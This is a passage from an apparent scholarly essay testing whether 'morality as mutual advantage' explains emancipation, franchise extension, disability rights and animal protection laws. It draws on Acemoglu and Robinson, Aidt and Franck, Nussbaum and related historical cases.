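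The owners did well because they still had friends in the House of Lords and creditors in the City of London who wanted to be repaid. Ministers also needed cooperation from the colonial assemblies, which planters controlled. The planters' influence in Parliament was declining and had largely gone by the end of the decade, but in 1833 it was enough to secure a payment. Many politicians also believed that the state should not take lawful property without compensation, a principle that favoured existing owners. Slaves could make slavery risky by revolting, but they had no representatives in the negotiations.

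However, the payment to owners is evidence that a bargain between owners and slaves would not have been enough to end slavery. Free labour in the British West Indies was less efficient than forced labour, so most owners stood to lose by freeing their workers. Taxpayers covered part of the loss. They avoided some of the cost of future revolts, but £20 million was a lot to pay for that, and a government interested only in order could have spent the money on soldiers.

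In other countries, too, compensation depended heavily on the owners' power. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs, mainly for the former colonists, in return for recognising its independence. Haiti's freed people and their descendants had to pay the former owners.

### Soldiers and fugitives in the American Civil War

The United States held nearly four million slaves when the Civil War began in 1861. President Abraham Lincoln at first fought to preserve the Union without interfering with slavery where it existed. In May 1861 three slaves whom the Confederates had put to work on fortifications escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that they were "contraband of war", enemy property that he could lawfully keep. By the end of the war perhaps half a million slaves had reached Union lines.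 The historian W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), called this movement a general strike, because every worker who left deprived the Confederacy of labour and many then worked for the Union army.

The Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 declared slaves in rebel territory free and opened the army to Black men. About 180,000 served in it, most of them from slave states. In a public letter that August, Lincoln defended the policy to northerners who disliked it. He argued in openly contractual terms that Black soldiers needed a motive to risk their lives, that the motive was the promise of freedom, and that "the promise being made, must be kept." The Proclamation also left out the slave states that had stayed in the Union, where Lincoln needed the owners' loyalty more than he needed their slaves.

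Mutual advantage explains less about the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865. It freed people in Kentucky and Delaware, along with women, children and old people who could never have served as soldiers. The amendment helped the North by removing the cause of the war and weakening the planters who had led the rebellion. But Congress passed it in January 1865, when victory was near and the need for recruits was falling. Lincoln and many in his party had opposed slavery on moral grounds for years. Without the fugitives and soldiers, they might have taken much longer to win a majority.

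Compensation again depended partly on what the government needed from the owners. In 1862 Congress paid loyal owners in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each slave it freed. Defeated Confederates got nothing. Loyal owners in Kentucky also got nothing, but their representatives had helped to reject compensation in 1862, when Lincoln still had a reason to offer it.

### Why an elite might give away the vote

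Most people without the vote in nineteenth-century Europe were poor and free, and they could riot. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built a mathematical model in which a rich elite gives the poor the vote to prevent a revolution. They wanted to explain why the rich would do this rather than hand out money, since poor voters would be expected to tax the rich heavily and permanently.

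In the model, a rich minority starts with all the political power, and the majority is poor. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but each year there is a chance *q* that they can, for example after a bad harvest or a lost war. Any revolt is assumed to succeed. The poor then take everything the rich own, but the fighting destroys part of it.

In a dangerous year, the elite can do nothing, pay the poor out of taxes, or extend the vote. The poor then decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote, they choose the highest tax that the rich cannot escape by moving their wealth out of the taxed economy. Another assumption of the model is that the elite cannot take the vote back.

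Suppose that four-fifths of people are poor and earn 1 unit a year, while each rich person earns 11. The highest workable tax is 40 per cent, and the government shares the proceeds equally. A revolution would destroy 60 per cent of the country's wealth. The yearly incomes are then:

| Outcome | Each poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| The elite concedes nothing | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| The poor get the vote | 1.8 | 7.8 |
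| The poor revolt | 1.5 | 0 |

If the elite concedes nothing in a dangerous year, the poor revolt, because 1.5 is better than 1. Transfers at the full 40 per cent would raise their income to 1.8 for that year, but the elite has no reason to continue once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so a promise of future payments is not credible. Suppose also that people value each future year at nine-tenths of the year before. The elite's best offer without the vote is then worth the same to a poor person as a steady income of

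1.08 + 0.72*q*

If one year in ten is dangerous, the offer is worth about 1.15, well below the 1.5 from revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote, which commits it to sharing its income in quiet years too. If four years in five are dangerous, the offer is worth about 1.66, and the poor will accept transfers because they expect to be able to demand them again soon. The rich can pay less than the maximum and keep an average of about 9 each, more than they would have after extending the vote. Transfers alone are enough to prevent revolution once *q* exceeds about 0.58. In between, the result is less clear-cut, because poor people who expect to win the vote at the next crisis may accept money now.

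The model implies that a group that is dangerous only occasionally is more likely to get the vote than one that is always dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under Bismarck while Britain extended the vote. They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the British reform bill in 1831: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The model works even if nobody in the elite thinks the poor deserve representation.

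### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Aidt and Franck tested whether fear of revolution helped pass Grey's bill. Farm labourers, angry about low wages and threshing machines, rioted across southern and eastern England between August 1830 and the spring of 1831. They signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Most of the riots took place between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was in effect a vote on reform. The Whigs supported the bill and most Tories opposed it.

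Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After controlling for how each constituency had voted before, they found that one more riot nearby was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the Whigs' share of its seats. The average Whig share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent between the elections, and on this estimate the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1. Aidt and Franck call that about half of the rise, though it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole rise.

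Two checks make coincidence less likely. The riots did not predict the 1830 results, which came before them, and riots more than fifty kilometres away had no clear effect in 1831. Voters seem to have reacted to local violence they had seen or heard about.

The labourers who rioted got no vote, though, and the Whig government sent troops against them. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, mostly by adding people with some property. Aidt and Franck think voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers who might otherwise have led the rural poor in a revolution. This was a bargain with the labourers' possible allies, and it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model poorly, because in that model giving the vote to a minority does not commit the elite to anything.

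Aidt and Franck caution that the election was one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and that the riots do not explain why the Whig leaders already wanted reform. Their later paper, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), examines the Commons vote of March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important part. Urban violence had some influence on members, but rural violence did not.

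### Unrest and representation in Russia

Fear could also lead an elite to give people less power. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II said it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below, and he freed the serfs in 1861. As in Britain, the owners protected themselves, since local nobles largely controlled how estates were divided and arranged the land settlements in their own favour. In 1864 the government set up elected district assemblies (*zemstvos*) with a fixed number of seats for peasants.

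Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, compared the peasants' share of seats in 365 districts with the number of years from 1851 to 1863 in which peasants there caused disturbances. In a direct comparison, the peasants' share was only about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district than in a fairly quiet one. But the records of unrest are patchy, which tends to hide any relationship, so they also estimated unrest from the extent of serfdom in each district, since areas with more serfs had more disturbances. On that estimate, the peasants' share fell from 48.3 per cent in a fairly quiet district to 38.5 per cent in a fairly restless one. This larger difference depends on serfdom having affected the seats only through unrest, but a second estimate, based on religious divisions, was similar though less precise.

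Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies a negative relationship between unrest and representation, because a group that is often dangerous can get transfers without representation. If so, restless districts without an assembly should have received more from the government later. Dower and colleagues examined where rural schools were built between 1860 and 1880 and found the opposite. Their results support the model's prediction about seats but count against its explanation.

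A simpler explanation is that officials did not want to give seats to people they feared. In Solikamskii district, which had a history of large peasant mobilisations, they gave the landed gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In the quieter Chuvash districts, which had similar numbers of nobles, they let peasants dominate. The power to disrupt did not reliably win peasants better terms, just as Turner's revolt had not won them for slaves in Virginia.

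### What men stood to gain from women's rights

Married women in nineteenth-century England and the United States gained rights over property and children decades before they could vote. Their husbands had held nearly all legal authority over them, and only men could change the law. In *Women's Liberation*, Doepke and Tertilt (2009) describe this as men voluntarily giving up power and offer an economic explanation.

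In their model, the law determines a wife's bargaining power with her husband. Every man would prefer his own wife to have no rights. But he cares about his daughters, who will marry other men, and he wants his children to marry well-educated people. Mothers with more power spend more on their children's education. As technology makes education more valuable, a man eventually gains more from other men's wives having rights than he loses from his own wife having them. He will then support a law that binds all husbands, including himself.

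This resembles Hobbes's second law of nature, but the agreement is among men, and the women who benefit are not parties to it. It also depends on fathers' concern for their daughters, a concern that Gauthier's "non-tuistic" bargainers by definition lack. Doepke and Tertilt's argument therefore shows how a group without political power can gain from an agreement among others, but the men who make the agreement are not purely self-interested.

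The vote is harder to explain in this way. Emmeline Pankhurst helped lead the British suffragettes, who bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, and she insisted that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised". Acemoglu and Robinson think instead that the suffragettes never seriously threatened revolution and that British women got the vote mostly because social attitudes had changed. They also think votes for women did little to redistribute income from rich to poor. If so, the elite lost little by acting on its changing values, and the reform is only weak evidence that powerful people will make large sacrifices for others.

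### What bargaining leaves over

Mutual advantage explains much about when people gained freedom or the vote and on what terms, such as why France abolished slavery while fighting for its richest colony, and why Britain compensated slave owners but not the slaves. It explains much less about why people with no stake in slavery wanted to end it. Saint-Domingue's rebels won largely by their own strength, but Jamaica's rebels were defeated, and the British public that took up their cause lived thousands of miles from any danger.

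Some of these outsiders supported emancipation despite serious hardship. During the American Civil War the Union blockade cut off cotton to Lancashire, and hundreds of thousands of people there came to depend on relief. On 31 December 1862 a meeting in Manchester, attended by many working men, sent Lincoln an address supporting the Union and urging him to complete emancipation. Opinion in the region was divided, and meetings in other cotton towns called for Britain to recognise the Confederacy, so the address is evidence only of some workers' views.

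A slaveholder who freed his own slaves is a clearer case, because he made the decision alone and bore the loss himself. Robert Carter III, one of the richest planters in Virginia, signed a deed to free more than 450 people in stages. It was dated 1 August 1791, three weeks before the rising in Saint-Domingue, and nothing suggests that he feared one on his own estates. He had begun to grow less tobacco and more wheat, which needed fewer workers, but he could have sold the people he no longer needed. He wrote that keeping them in slavery was "contrary to the true principles of Religion and Justice". Some of his neighbours objected, and very few other planters on his scale freed their slaves.

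## Disabled people and the capabilities critique of the social contract

A person with a profound cognitive disability cannot burn cane fields or join an army, as enslaved people could, or riot, as poor people without the vote could. She may also never produce anything that others could take or bargain for. In the earlier worked example, she is the party who has no output, cannot resist, and gets nothing. Yet rich countries now spend large sums on the care and schooling of such people, which critics of mutual-advantage morality count among their best evidence.

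The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the fullest case from disability in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which grew out of her lectures *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003). Her main argument is that a theory of justice as a deal for mutual advantage cannot explain what a society owes to its severely disabled members. She also makes the historical claim that the growing inclusion of disabled people is evidence that people "aim at justice for its own sake". This historical claim needs its own evidence, because her main argument is about justification and could be right even if disabled people had won all their rights by lobbying.

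### Sesha, Jamie and Arthur

Nussbaum builds her argument around three people. Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, and was in her late twenties when Nussbaum gave the lectures. She will never walk, talk or read, and other people have to wash, dress and feed her, but she sways to music, loves pretty dresses and hugs her parents. Jamie, the son of the literary critic Michael Bérubé, has Down syndrome. He needed a feeding tube as a baby, and by three he had several therapists and a place in an ordinary preschool class. Nussbaum expects him to hold some kind of job one day. Arthur, her nephew, has Asperger and Tourette syndromes. According to *Disability and the Social Contract* (Silvers and Stein 2007), a review of the book, Nussbaum describes him as understanding the theory of relativity but having few social skills and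 seeming unable to learn them.

Nussbaum doubts that any of the three will repay society economically for educating them. She then asks what a social contract would offer them.

Nussbaum describes the contract tradition as assuming that the parties are "free, equal, and independent", a phrase she takes from Locke, and that they join because each expects to gain. People who want to gain from a deal have no reason to include someone who will need more from them than that person can contribute. Nussbaum objects that the tradition merges the question of who chooses the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. The parties choose principles to govern their dealings with one another, so the principles don't protect anyone absent from the negotiation. Being left out of writing the rules might not matter much if the rules still protected those left out, as laws give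 rights to babies who had no part in writing them.

Gauthier openly accepted this result. He thought old people had paid for their care by working earlier in life, whereas people with severe lifelong disabilities had not. He wrote that talk of helping them live "productive lives", when they need services worth more than anything they could produce, hides an issue that "understandably, no one wants to face".

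Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's race, class and sex from them, and it could have hidden their disabilities too. Instead, he let the parties know that their strength and intelligence fall within the normal range, and he described citizens as "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He called care for everyone else "a pressing practical question" but left it to a later stage, when legislators could weigh its cost against other government spending. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he acknowledged that his theory "may fail" on the problems of disability and the treatment of animals, and he did not decide whether they were problems of justice.

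Nussbaum thinks the postponement does harm. Once citizens have fixed the basic principles without considering Sesha, legislators who help her are being charitable, because those principles give her no claim to help. The omission also distorts the principles for everyone else. Rawls's list of primary goods, the things he presumes any citizen will want, includes liberties, income and wealth but not care. Yet everyone needs care as a child, and most people need it again through illness or old age. Nussbaum cites an official estimate from 1998 that nearly one American household in four was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty.

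Nussbaum also explains why Rawls could not easily extend the veil to cover disability. He identified the worst-off members of society by their income and wealth, but the economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that someone who needs a wheelchair may be much worse off than others with the same income. To account for this, Rawls would have needed a more complicated measure and would have lost the clear ranking on which his principles depend. Nussbaum's other explanation is that adapting workplaces for rare disabilities usually costs more than it returns, so parties seeking mutual advantage would refuse. This is less convincing as a point about Rawls, since parties who might turn out to be disabled would have a selfish reason to insure themselves.

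### Whether Rawls's theory is a bargain

Samuel Freeman, an American philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis under Rawls, defended him in a 2006 review of Nussbaum's book. As Lister reports, Freeman distinguished the parties behind the veil from the citizens who use the veil to think about justice. The parties look after their own interests because Rawls designed them that way, but the citizens want fair terms. Freeman also argued that Rawls always used "mutual advantage" to mean benefit compared with a fair starting point. By that measure, the forced labourer in the earlier example, who was offered half a unit out of 14, would not count as benefiting.

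Rawls thought that people owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not that person can retaliate or produce anything. By this standard Arthur qualifies, and so does someone with a purely physical disability, however severe. Jamie probably does too, but Sesha probably doesn't. Freeman notes that Rawls called the capacity sufficient for a claim to justice and did not say it was necessary. But Lister finds Rawls's reason for this pragmatic. Rawls thought withholding justice from people who lacked the capacity would put just institutions at risk, which is a reason to protect Sesha for the sake of everyone else.

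The political philosopher Jonathan Quong concedes more to Nussbaum. He holds that the principles for sharing the benefits of cooperation apply only among people who contribute, but that everyone also has a natural duty to help those in distress. When helping takes many people, he thinks the state may force each of them to do their part. This would give Sesha tax-funded care. Lister objects that Quong's position looks ad hoc, because it depends more on the conviction that disabled people must have some claim than on anything in the theory. It also seems to give Sesha less than other citizens get, since a duty to relieve distress does not require sharing wealth fairly.

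Lister's own answer is to distinguish people who are unwilling to reciprocate from people who are unable to. In *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* (2011), he concludes that disabled people do not fall outside distributive justice. He thinks the purpose of fair sharing is a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Society should therefore, in his view, pay for the services and adaptations that disabled people need to take part in social life, so that they don't have to depend on particular people's goodwill.

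However, the same reasoning excludes some people. A being wholly incapable of mutual recognition cannot be a party to such a relationship, and Lister accepts that others owe it humane treatment but not justice. Hume also separated justice from humanity, but he excluded from justice creatures that could not make us feel their resentment, whereas Lister excludes those that cannot recognise others. Nussbaum thinks Sesha does reciprocate, by hugging her carers and showing that she enjoys their company. Lister agrees that contract theorists needn't set a very high standard for reciprocity, but a person with no awareness of others would still not meet it.

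Scanlon suggested another way to include such people, in which the contracting parties act as trustees for those who cannot take part. Nussbaum objects that if Rawls adopted this idea, Sesha would count only because some contributor happened to care about her. *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, by Beaudry, similarly argues that recent contract theories either fail to secure the moral status of people with severe intellectual disabilities or make that status derivative or contingent.

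Nussbaum's critique therefore applies fully to Gauthier, who would accept her description of his theory and deny that it is a fault. It applies only partly to Rawls. Nussbaum emphasises that he kept Hume's circumstances of justice, including rough equality, and so never fully gave up the idea of a bargain. But Freeman seems right that Rawls did not make people's claims depend on their bargaining power, so a history of powerful people protecting the weak is not evidence against him. Her stronger objections to Rawls are that he had no good reason to leave illness and disability out of the choice of basic principles, and that he thought of persons mainly as rational and moral agents. That view of persons comes from Kant, as Nussbaum acknowledges, and a theory without bargaining could have the same fault.

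### Who counts as productive

Silvers and Stein question the assumption that disabled people take more than they give, which Nussbaum partly shares with the theorists she criticises. They point out that some disabled people need no adaptations and that most adaptations cost very little. When people do need them, it is mostly because of how others have chosen to build and organise things. This view is close to the social model of disability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* contrasts with a medical model that treats the disadvantages as inherent in the disability.

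The difference can reverse a contractarian calculation. Suppose that a level entrance would have added 1 unit to the cost of a new office, that replacing the steps later costs 20, and that a wheelchair user who could get in would earn the firm an extra 10. Employing her now loses the firm 10 units because it has to replace the steps. If the architect had included a level entrance from the start, employing her would have gained the firm 9. Her abilities are the same in both cases, so a theorist who calls her unproductive is attributing to her a loss that the architect's decision caused.

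Nussbaum makes some of the same points. She observes that nobody calls commuters unproductive for needing roads and buses, and that wheelchair racers finish marathons faster than runners. But she doesn't think these points are enough to defend social contract theory. She believes that adaptations for uncommon disabilities generally cost more than they return, and that some people could not hold a job in any environment.

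The disagreement about cost is empirical. Silvers and Stein have the better case for many physical disabilities, especially where new buildings can include access from the start. Nussbaum is right about Sesha, whom no change to a building would make employable. This difference affects what the history can show, because if disabled people could contribute and others had shut them out, including them may well have benefited everyone, and a mutual-advantage theorist can easily explain it.

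### Dignity and the list of capabilities

Nussbaum's alternative is her version of the capabilities approach, which Sen originated in economics. Its central idea is to judge how well people are doing by what they can actually do and be, because people with the same income may be able to lead very different lives. Nussbaum uses it to define the minimum that a just society owes each of its members.

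Nussbaum bases this minimum on dignity. Kant located human dignity in reason, which he thought set people apart from other animals. Nussbaum follows Aristotle in treating people as social animals who are born helpless and often die dependent, and she thinks their neediness is part of their dignity. In her view, people cooperate partly out of compassion and love of justice, so justice can apply even where power is very unequal. Her theory is subject-centred in Buchanan's sense, since Sesha's claim comes from what Sesha is and needs.

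Her list has ten capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including freedom of movement and safety from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- forming emotional attachments
- practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life
- living with others on terms that protect self-respect
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
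- control over one's political and material surroundings

A just state brings every citizen up to a threshold on each of these capabilities, even if some people need far more resources than others. It must not make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another, so excellent hospitals would not excuse keeping girls out of school. People remain free not to use a capability. Nussbaum applies the same list to Sesha as to everyone else, and where Sesha cannot reach the threshold, society should bring her as close to it as possible.

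Nussbaum extends the approach to animals because she thinks there are many kinds of animal dignity. Rawls thought people owe animals "compassion and humanity" but left them outside his theory of justice, since they cannot reciprocate. Nussbaum gives each sentient animal a claim to a decent life by the standards of its own species. She uses the same standard to distinguish Sesha from a chimpanzee with comparable abilities. The chimpanzee can flourish in its own way, whereas Sesha's abilities fall far short of what is usual for human beings. But this standard is awkward for a theory based on what each individual is like, because it can give two beings with the same abilities very different claims.

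Another difficulty is deciding who settles the list of capabilities. Sen has declined to endorse one because he thinks it would undercut democratic discussion. Nussbaum hopes that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept hers, each for their own reasons. That seems plausible for health but much less so for reproductive choice, which is also on her list. Sesha could not take part in the discussion under either approach. Other people would have to judge what she needs, as they would under a contract, though Nussbaum at least tells them to judge for Sesha's sake.

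In *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all*, a reply to Nussbaum, Jamie's father endorses her critique of the social contract but observes that she relies on guardians to act for people with severe cognitive disabilities, while disability scholars have tended to emphasise disabled people representing themselves. That emphasis suits people who can state their own views, or learn to with help, but it is hard to apply to someone who cannot express any.

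Silvers and Stein object to the threshold, using the case of Amy Rowley, a deaf schoolgirl in New York State. She was an excellent lip-reader and performed better than average, although she understood only about half of what people said in class. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that her school did not have to give her a sign-language interpreter, because she was getting an adequate education. Silvers and Stein argue that Nussbaum's theory leads to the same decision, since Amy was above any reasonable threshold. But her hearing classmates had the chance to do as well as their talents allowed.

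They also worry that a theory which defines a dignified human life by a list of abilities will stigmatise people who lack them. Deaf people already face pressure to accept cochlear implants, and a society committed to raising everyone's capabilities might blame those who refuse.

Lister points out that Nussbaum's ample minimum is less egalitarian than Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. But he doesn't think Rawls's principle can simply be extended to natural abilities, because society would then have to spend vast sums on ever smaller improvements for the most disabled person. Nussbaum's theory has a similar problem with anyone who can never reach the minimum, since there is no obvious point at which to stop trying to bring that person closer to it. She accepts that there are limits at the margin but does not say where they are.

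### How disabled children got into American schools

In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the Cambridge schools to exclude John Watson, a boy with an intellectual disability. The judges accepted that he was neither harmful nor disobedient, but they thought his appearance and unusual behaviour disturbed the other children. Such exclusions remained common. In 1975 Congress found that about a million disabled children were entirely outside the public schools.

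Parents did much to change this. The Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children, which parents founded in 1949, sued the state, and in 1972 a federal court approved a settlement that gave children with intellectual disabilities a free and appropriate education. The same year, in *Mills v. Board of Education*, a court in Washington, D.C., ruled for children with a wider range of disabilities. The city said it lacked the money, but the court answered that any shortage must not fall more heavily on disabled children than on others. Nussbaum stresses that the court relied on an earlier welfare case, in which the Supreme Court described the nation's basic commitment as fostering "the dignity and well-being of all persons within its borders".

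Congress turned these rulings into national law with the Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975. States that took federal money under the Act had to offer every disabled child a free education suited to that child's needs and write a plan for each child. The House passed the final bill by 404 votes to 7 and the Senate by 87 to 7.

Some of the arguments for the Act appealed to taxpayers' interests. The Senate committee responsible for the bill warned that without it, the public would spend billions supporting people who could have become productive with proper schooling. The parents also had votes, lawyers and some powerful allies. President John F. Kennedy's sister Rosemary had an intellectual disability, and his family had made the subject respectable in Washington a decade earlier.

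Members of Congress nevertheless had reason to expect a net cost, at least for the most severely disabled children. President Gerald Ford signed the Act while complaining that it promised more than the federal government could deliver. Congress has never paid the full share of the cost that it set as its target, so state and local taxpayers have covered much of the rest. By 2000, American schools were spending about twice as much on the average disabled pupil as on other pupils.

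### The sit-in of 1977 and the laws that followed

Disabled adults campaigned for themselves. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money. Congressional staff had modelled its wording on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The section attracted little attention at first and had little practical effect until the government issued regulations, which officials delayed for four years.

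On 5 April 1977, disabled protesters and their supporters occupied offices of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in several cities. In San Francisco about 150 people stayed for more than three weeks, many of them without their usual carers or equipment. The Black Panther Party brought them hot meals. The department's secretary, Joseph Califano, signed the regulations on 28 April.

The protesters had some bargaining power, though of an unusual kind. Closing part of a government office for a few weeks did little economic damage. The police could easily have cleared the building, but officials did not want the public to see people carried out of their wheelchairs. The protest therefore worked partly because onlookers cared about the protesters. A mutual-advantage theorist can explain why Califano gave in to embarrassment, but still has to explain why the public would have found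 his refusal shameful.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 went further, covering private employers, shops and transport. Congress put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million, many of them potential voters. In March 1990 about 60 protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol to demand that the House pass the bill. Supporters also argued that the law would save money. When President George H. W. Bush signed it, he said that keeping disabled people dependent cost the country almost $200 billion a year. Employers had to make reasonable adaptations unless these would cause "undue hardship".

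These laws are weak evidence against morality as mutual advantage. The people they mainly helped could vote, sue and organise, and some held high office. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. The law limited the costs to employers, and many supporters expected the country as a whole to gain. They were too optimistic about jobs, since the employment rate of disabled Americans fell during the 1990s, but nobody knew that in 1990. Many supporters also acted out of concern for others. Tom Harkin, the chief sponsor in the Senate, had a deaf brother. But because power, expected savings and sympathy all favoured these laws, their passage does not show that sympathy alone would have been enough.

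The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006. Organisations of disabled people helped to draft it, under the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Nearly every country has since joined. The treaty expressly includes people who need more intensive support, and it requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this requirement as ruling out guardians who make decisions in a disabled person's place. That interpretation conflicts with Nussbaum's approach, which allows such guardians. Canada and Australia had declared when they joined that they would keep some forms of substitute decision-making.

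The Convention is weaker evidence than the American schooling law that the powerful will bear costs. A government can ratify it for its reputation and then spend very little. The United States signed it in 2009, but in 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of ratifying it, even though supporters argued it would require no change to American law.

### People who could not organise

People with profound cognitive disabilities gained some of their rights through the same laws, but they could not have demanded those rights. Sesha cannot join a sit-in or threaten to vote for someone else. If the first test concerned only a person's own ability to contribute or disrupt, she would clearly lack power.

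Sesha's parents do have some power, however, and politicians may help her to please them. Parents' devotion to a child who can never repay them is hard to explain as a bargain, and Gauthier's agents, who take no interest in one another's interests, would not feel it. But a defender of morality as mutual advantage could say that everyone else's support is a concession to parents. The treatment of disabled children who had no parents to fight for them is therefore a better test.

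The 1975 Act required states to appoint someone to stand in for the parents of any disabled child whose parents were unknown or unavailable, or who was a ward of the state. It also required them to give priority to children who were getting no education, and then to the most severely disabled of those whose education was inadequate. A Congress interested only in producing future taxpayers would have started with the children most likely to find work. However, covering children without parents added little to the total cost, and lawyers drafting a universal right might have included them routinely.

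The cost is clearer in the case of Timothy W., who was born in 1975 with severe brain damage that left him quadriplegic and profoundly intellectually disabled. The school district in Rochester, New Hampshire, refused to educate him because it believed he could not benefit, and in 1988 a federal judge agreed. An appeals court overturned the decision the following year, holding that the Act covers every disabled child, however severe the disability, and that a child does not have to show an ability to benefit. Nobody could have expected Timothy's education to pay for itself. The burden on each taxpayer was small because there are few such children, so the case shows people accepting a loss that was certain but small.

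The motive is harder to establish. Voters may have wanted protection in case they or their future children became disabled. They may also have thought, as Rawls did, that denying rights to the least able people would put others at risk. But safe, basic custodial care would have served those motives just as well, and it is cheaper than an individual education plan. The federal judges who decided *Mills* and Timothy's appeal had lifetime appointments, so they had no votes to win. Concern for the children seems the simplest explanation of why at least some of the people who made the law took it as far as they did.

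Such concern has changed over time. American states forcibly sterilised people with intellectual disabilities for much of the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany killed disabled people in large numbers. In 1967 nearly 195,000 Americans with intellectual disabilities lived in large state institutions, many of which were overcrowded and filthy. Their own bargaining power was close to zero then, and it still was in 1975, when Congress gave disabled children a right to schooling. An increase in their power therefore cannot explain the change. Their parents' growing influence explains part of it, but those parents were a small minority and had to persuade courts, legislators and taxpayers who had no disabled children.

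## Laws protecting animals

Some support for disabled people may be self-interested, since anyone could become disabled or have a disabled child. That motive doesn't help animals, because people can't become animals, and animals have no relatives who can vote or hire lawyers. Animals also can't organise. A horse can kick and a bull can gore, but neither can use the threat of injury to bargain for better treatment. A farm animal is like the weak party in the earlier worked example, who produces 10 units and gets nothing because the strong party can take all 10.

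Even without a law, owners have a reason to feed their animals, because a starved cow gives little milk. A law matters mostly where the owner's interest conflicts with the animal's. Buchanan and his co-author Russell Powell therefore cite animal protection laws as evidence that moral concern can reach beings without strategic capacities. However, the laws differ a good deal in whom they restrain and how heavy a burden they impose.

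### Martin's Act

Historians usually count the UK Parliament's *Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* (1822) as the first national law against cruelty to animals. It became known as Martin's Act, after its sponsor, the Irish MP Richard Martin. The Act made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treat a horse, donkey, cow, sheep or other cattle. Magistrates could fine offenders between ten shillings and £5, and could imprison those who didn't pay for up to three months.

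Many MPs found the idea funny. In an 1821 debate on an earlier version of the bill, laughter drowned out much of one MP's speech when he proposed protecting asses too. Others had serious objections. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, James Scarlett disapproved of cruelty but could not see where the principle would stop, or why the law should not also punish people for boiling lobsters. Few MPs voted. Hansard's *Ill Treatment of Cattle Bill* records that the bill passed its second reading, the main vote on its principle, by 29 to 18.

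The Act seems to have had some effect. In 1825 one MP complained that coachmen could not whip a horse without "some ingenious gentleman's coming forward to call him to order". Another thought the Act had done great good at Smithfield, London's livestock market. But when Martin asked that year for permission to introduce heavier penalties, the Commons refused by 33 votes to 23, according to Hansard.

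The UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act* (1835) replaced his Act. It covered dogs and other domestic animals and banned premises for bull-baiting, dog-fighting and cock-fighting. Anyone who impounded an animal now had to feed it. Slaughterers who bought worn-out horses had to feed them and kill them within three days. The maximum fine for ill-treatment fell from £5 to £2, but half of each fine went to the person who brought the prosecution.

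### The European ban on barren battery cages

Both Acts dealt mainly with people who beat, baited or neglected particular animals. A hen on a twentieth-century egg farm could spend her whole laying life in a wire cage too small for her to spread her wings, even if no worker ever struck her. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) banned these barren cages from 1 January 2012. In the meantime, each hen had to have at least 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. "Enriched" cages remained lawful if they provided 750 square centimetres per hen, a nest, a perch and litter to scratch in. Farms with fewer than 350 hens were exempt.

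The European Commission began proceedings against 13 member states that missed the deadline despite twelve years' notice, and the EU's court later ruled against Greece and Italy. Farmers were also free to sell their old cages. In *Unconstrained trade*, Ferguson (2023) compared exports of poultry equipment with exports of other farm machinery and found that poultry equipment sales to countries outside the EU rose around the time of the bans. He concludes that some of the banned cages probably went to egg farms abroad, so the ban partly moved the practice elsewhere.

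WATTAgNet's *Cost of producing eggs sets new record highs around the globe* cites an estimate that eggs from enriched cages cost 11.5 per cent more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. Barn eggs cost another 15 per cent more, according to WATTAgNet's *EU egg producers coping with cage ban*. The Grocer's *Egg prices up after scramble to meet EU battery cage ban* reports that British producers alone spent £400 million complying with the ban.

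In March 2012 the campaign group Compassion in World Farming (2012) reported that wholesale egg prices had more than quadrupled since the start of January, though British shop prices had not yet changed. It blamed farmers who had left the conversion until the last minute. The lasting effect on prices is harder to isolate, because the cost of producing a conventional egg had already risen by 27 per cent between 2010 and 2012, almost entirely due to grain prices.

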